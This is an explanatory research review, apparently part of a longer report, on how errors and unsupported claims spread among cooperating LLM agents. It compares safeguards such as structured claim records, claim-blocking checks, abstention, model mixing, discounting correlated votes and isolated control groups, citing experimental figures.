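A label also has to stay intact when agents pass it on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent unsupported claims through chains of five agents that each summarized the last one's output. When the agents passed on only text, 63% of the claims still meant the same at the end, compared with 97% when they passed on a structured record of the claim's status, source, evidence and history.

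The structured format may account for some of this improvement, because a form with a field for the claim encourages exact copying. A form without source information would have been a useful control. Agents also preserved the records less reliably than the claims. Records stayed complete 84% to 94% of the time at each stage, so if failures were independent, only about 60% would stay complete through all five stages. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, none of the benchmarks it catalogs tests the whole chain.

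*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks suspect claims. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that the record contradicts, along with the conflicting evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, a fast mode labels it as unverified, while a strict mode uses a language model to check it against a knowledge base.

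To test this, the researchers planted one false claim in each task.

| Protection | Final output free of the planted claim | Tokens per successful task | Time per successful task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Fast mode | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Strict mode | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

An intermediate mode checked agents that coordinate or summarize others' work, and reached 93% with 30,800 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes, used here as a measure of computation). This choice of target was sensible because, in two systems with a central coordinator, a false claim planted with the coordinator reached every agent, whereas one planted with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

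The strict mode's checks had little effect without blocking. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but stopped the strict mode from blocking or returning claims, only 3% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2% without any protection. The program may do less well against mistakes that neither its record nor its knowledge base contradicts, and it could block a correct claim if the record is wrong.

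### Saying "I have no information"

In the certificate example, B, C, D and E could have reported that they had no information. The tally would then have been one yes and four abstentions, which is much harder to mistake for five checks. This would address event uncertainty directly, because onlookers would no longer have to guess who knows something.

Agents need the chance to answer "Unsure" before they have contact with one another, as with other private answers. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, where models could answer "Unsure", repeating a report of a false claim moved their answers from "Unsure" to "True". Phi4 answered "Unsure" for 68% of the false claims after one report but only 4% after three copies of it. For Gemini Pro, the figure fell from 89% to 41%.

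The way a group makes its decision also affects how well it recognises that it can't answer a question. In one of Kaesberg's tests, agents had to find answers in a text that sometimes didn't contain them. When the answer was missing, groups that had to reach a consensus did better than groups that voted. Kaesberg suggests that a few agents accepted a plausible wrong answer and others then voted for it. But voting did better when the text contained the answer, and it also scored higher overall (57 against 44 with the smaller model).

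A strict rule about who may vote can discard weak but useful evidence. If nine agents each have an independent signal that is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. If they all abstain because 60% seems too uncertain, the group learns nothing. Agents should therefore abstain only when they have no evidence. Otherwise, they should vote and state how strong their evidence is.

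In a market, traders may also have a reason to label their orders dishonestly. In the earlier example of nine purchases, onlookers could have valued the asset correctly if the buyers who were only reacting to others had labeled their orders that way. But a trader with private information would gain by using the same label to hide it. Galanis's agents mostly kept their facts to themselves, so an organizer could not count on honest labels.

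### Models whose errors differ

The measures above do not help if every agent makes the same mistake separately. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that share a fixed representation of the items they judge. Adding more such agents cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level, and no statistic calculated from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. The group needs either an outside check or an agent that represents the problem differently.

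Mixing models can reduce accuracy, because the alternatives may be weaker. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone.

Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern in groups that mixed GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o. Mixed groups took longer to agree than groups of copies of a single model, but their accuracy depended mainly on whether GPT-4o agents were in the majority.

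In another test, Han and colleagues found that a central agent agreed more often with agents running its own model than with agents running a different one. They call this a bias, but copies of one model would tend to agree even if the central agent never read the others' reports. Comparing its answers with and without the reports would show whether reading them increases the agreement.

A chain of different models can also distort a message. In Cao and Dou's text-only chain of five models, 31% of claims kept their meaning, compared with an average of 63% in chains that used one model throughout. More than half of the loss happened at one stage, when Mistral 7B took over and the share fell from 79% to 42%. The researchers tried only one order of models, so the cause may have been a problem at that stage rather than the mixing of models. Mixing models seems more promising when agents give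 separate first answers than when each agent rewrites the previous one's work.

### Discounting votes that share a source

When agents can't avoid sharing sources, a group can give their votes less weight. The simplest instruction is to count each source once, but this is exactly right only when later reports from the same source add no new information.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested the instruction in a setting where they could calculate the correct answer. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The last column assumes even odds before the reports.

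| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent reports | Correct probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Counting the source once gives 65% in every row, which is far too low in the first. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with no correlation, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

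GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and improved them by about as much when the reports were copies. An organization should therefore first measure how a model handles overlapping reports without the instruction, using tasks with known answers. The prompts in this experiment also stated how the reports depended on one another. In practice, someone has to estimate that dependence, and overestimating it will lead to real evidence being discarded.

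### An isolated control group

An organization can measure how much its agents influence one another by comparing them with agents that work alone, as Hao and colleagues did when they had copies of GPT-4o reconsider their answers without contact. The isolated agents need the same model, instructions, questions and number of rounds as the others.

Fadel and colleagues compared every discussion with a control in which isolated agents reread only their own messages. Variance fell by 70% to 86% on average in the groups, depending on who could read whose messages, and by 44% among the isolated agents. Nearly all of the isolated agents' drop came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may come from the prompts, since only the first prompt told agents how strongly to express their assigned opinion. The group ended with less variance than its isolated counterpart in 98 of 108 comparisons,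 so contact did have an effect, but a much smaller one than the groups' figures alone suggest.

In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended up on the same side rather than reaching a compromise. The questions had no right answers, so the agents' convergence was not necessarily a mistake.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for single votes, which checks whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbors' messages. Running several separate groups, as in the music chart experiments, would also show how much the outcome depends on early luck. But a control group can't reveal an error that all the agents share, because the isolated agents make it too.

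Isolated agents can't learn from their peers, which is a loss only if contact would have helped them. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), a simple algorithm earned more reward when it could observe others' discoveries, so there was something useful to learn. But GPT-OSS-20B agents earned only about half as much reward per unit of text when they could observe their peers as when they worked alone. Running a control group of isolated agents on one task in ten would add roughly 10% to computing costs and show whether contact improves the results.

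| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence in AI agents | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect private answers first | Copying and deference | Tested: a vote on first answers was about one point less accurate than debate | An extra call per agent, and small gains lost if no discussion follows |
| Hide or delay votes, or limit contact | Following a majority or an early lead | Tested: small or uncertain effects once discussion had begun | Slower agreement and possibly lower accuracy |
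| Pass on evidence and sources | One finding that looks like several | Tested: strong results when a program also blocked contradicted claims, mixed results for notes alone | About 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review |
| Allow "no information" | Guesses that look like evidence | Indirect: models used "Unsure" but abandoned it after repetition | Weak evidence may go unused, and traders may lie |
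| Mix models | Shared errors | Tested: slower agreement, with accuracy that depended on the stronger model's share | Weaker members, and lost meaning in chains |
| Discount correlated votes | Double counting | Tested: helped some models and harmed others | Real evidence discarded if the discount is too large |
| Keep an isolated control group | Unnoticed drift from independent judgement | Tested as a measurement, but it prevents nothing by itself | Extra computing, and no learning for the isolated agents |
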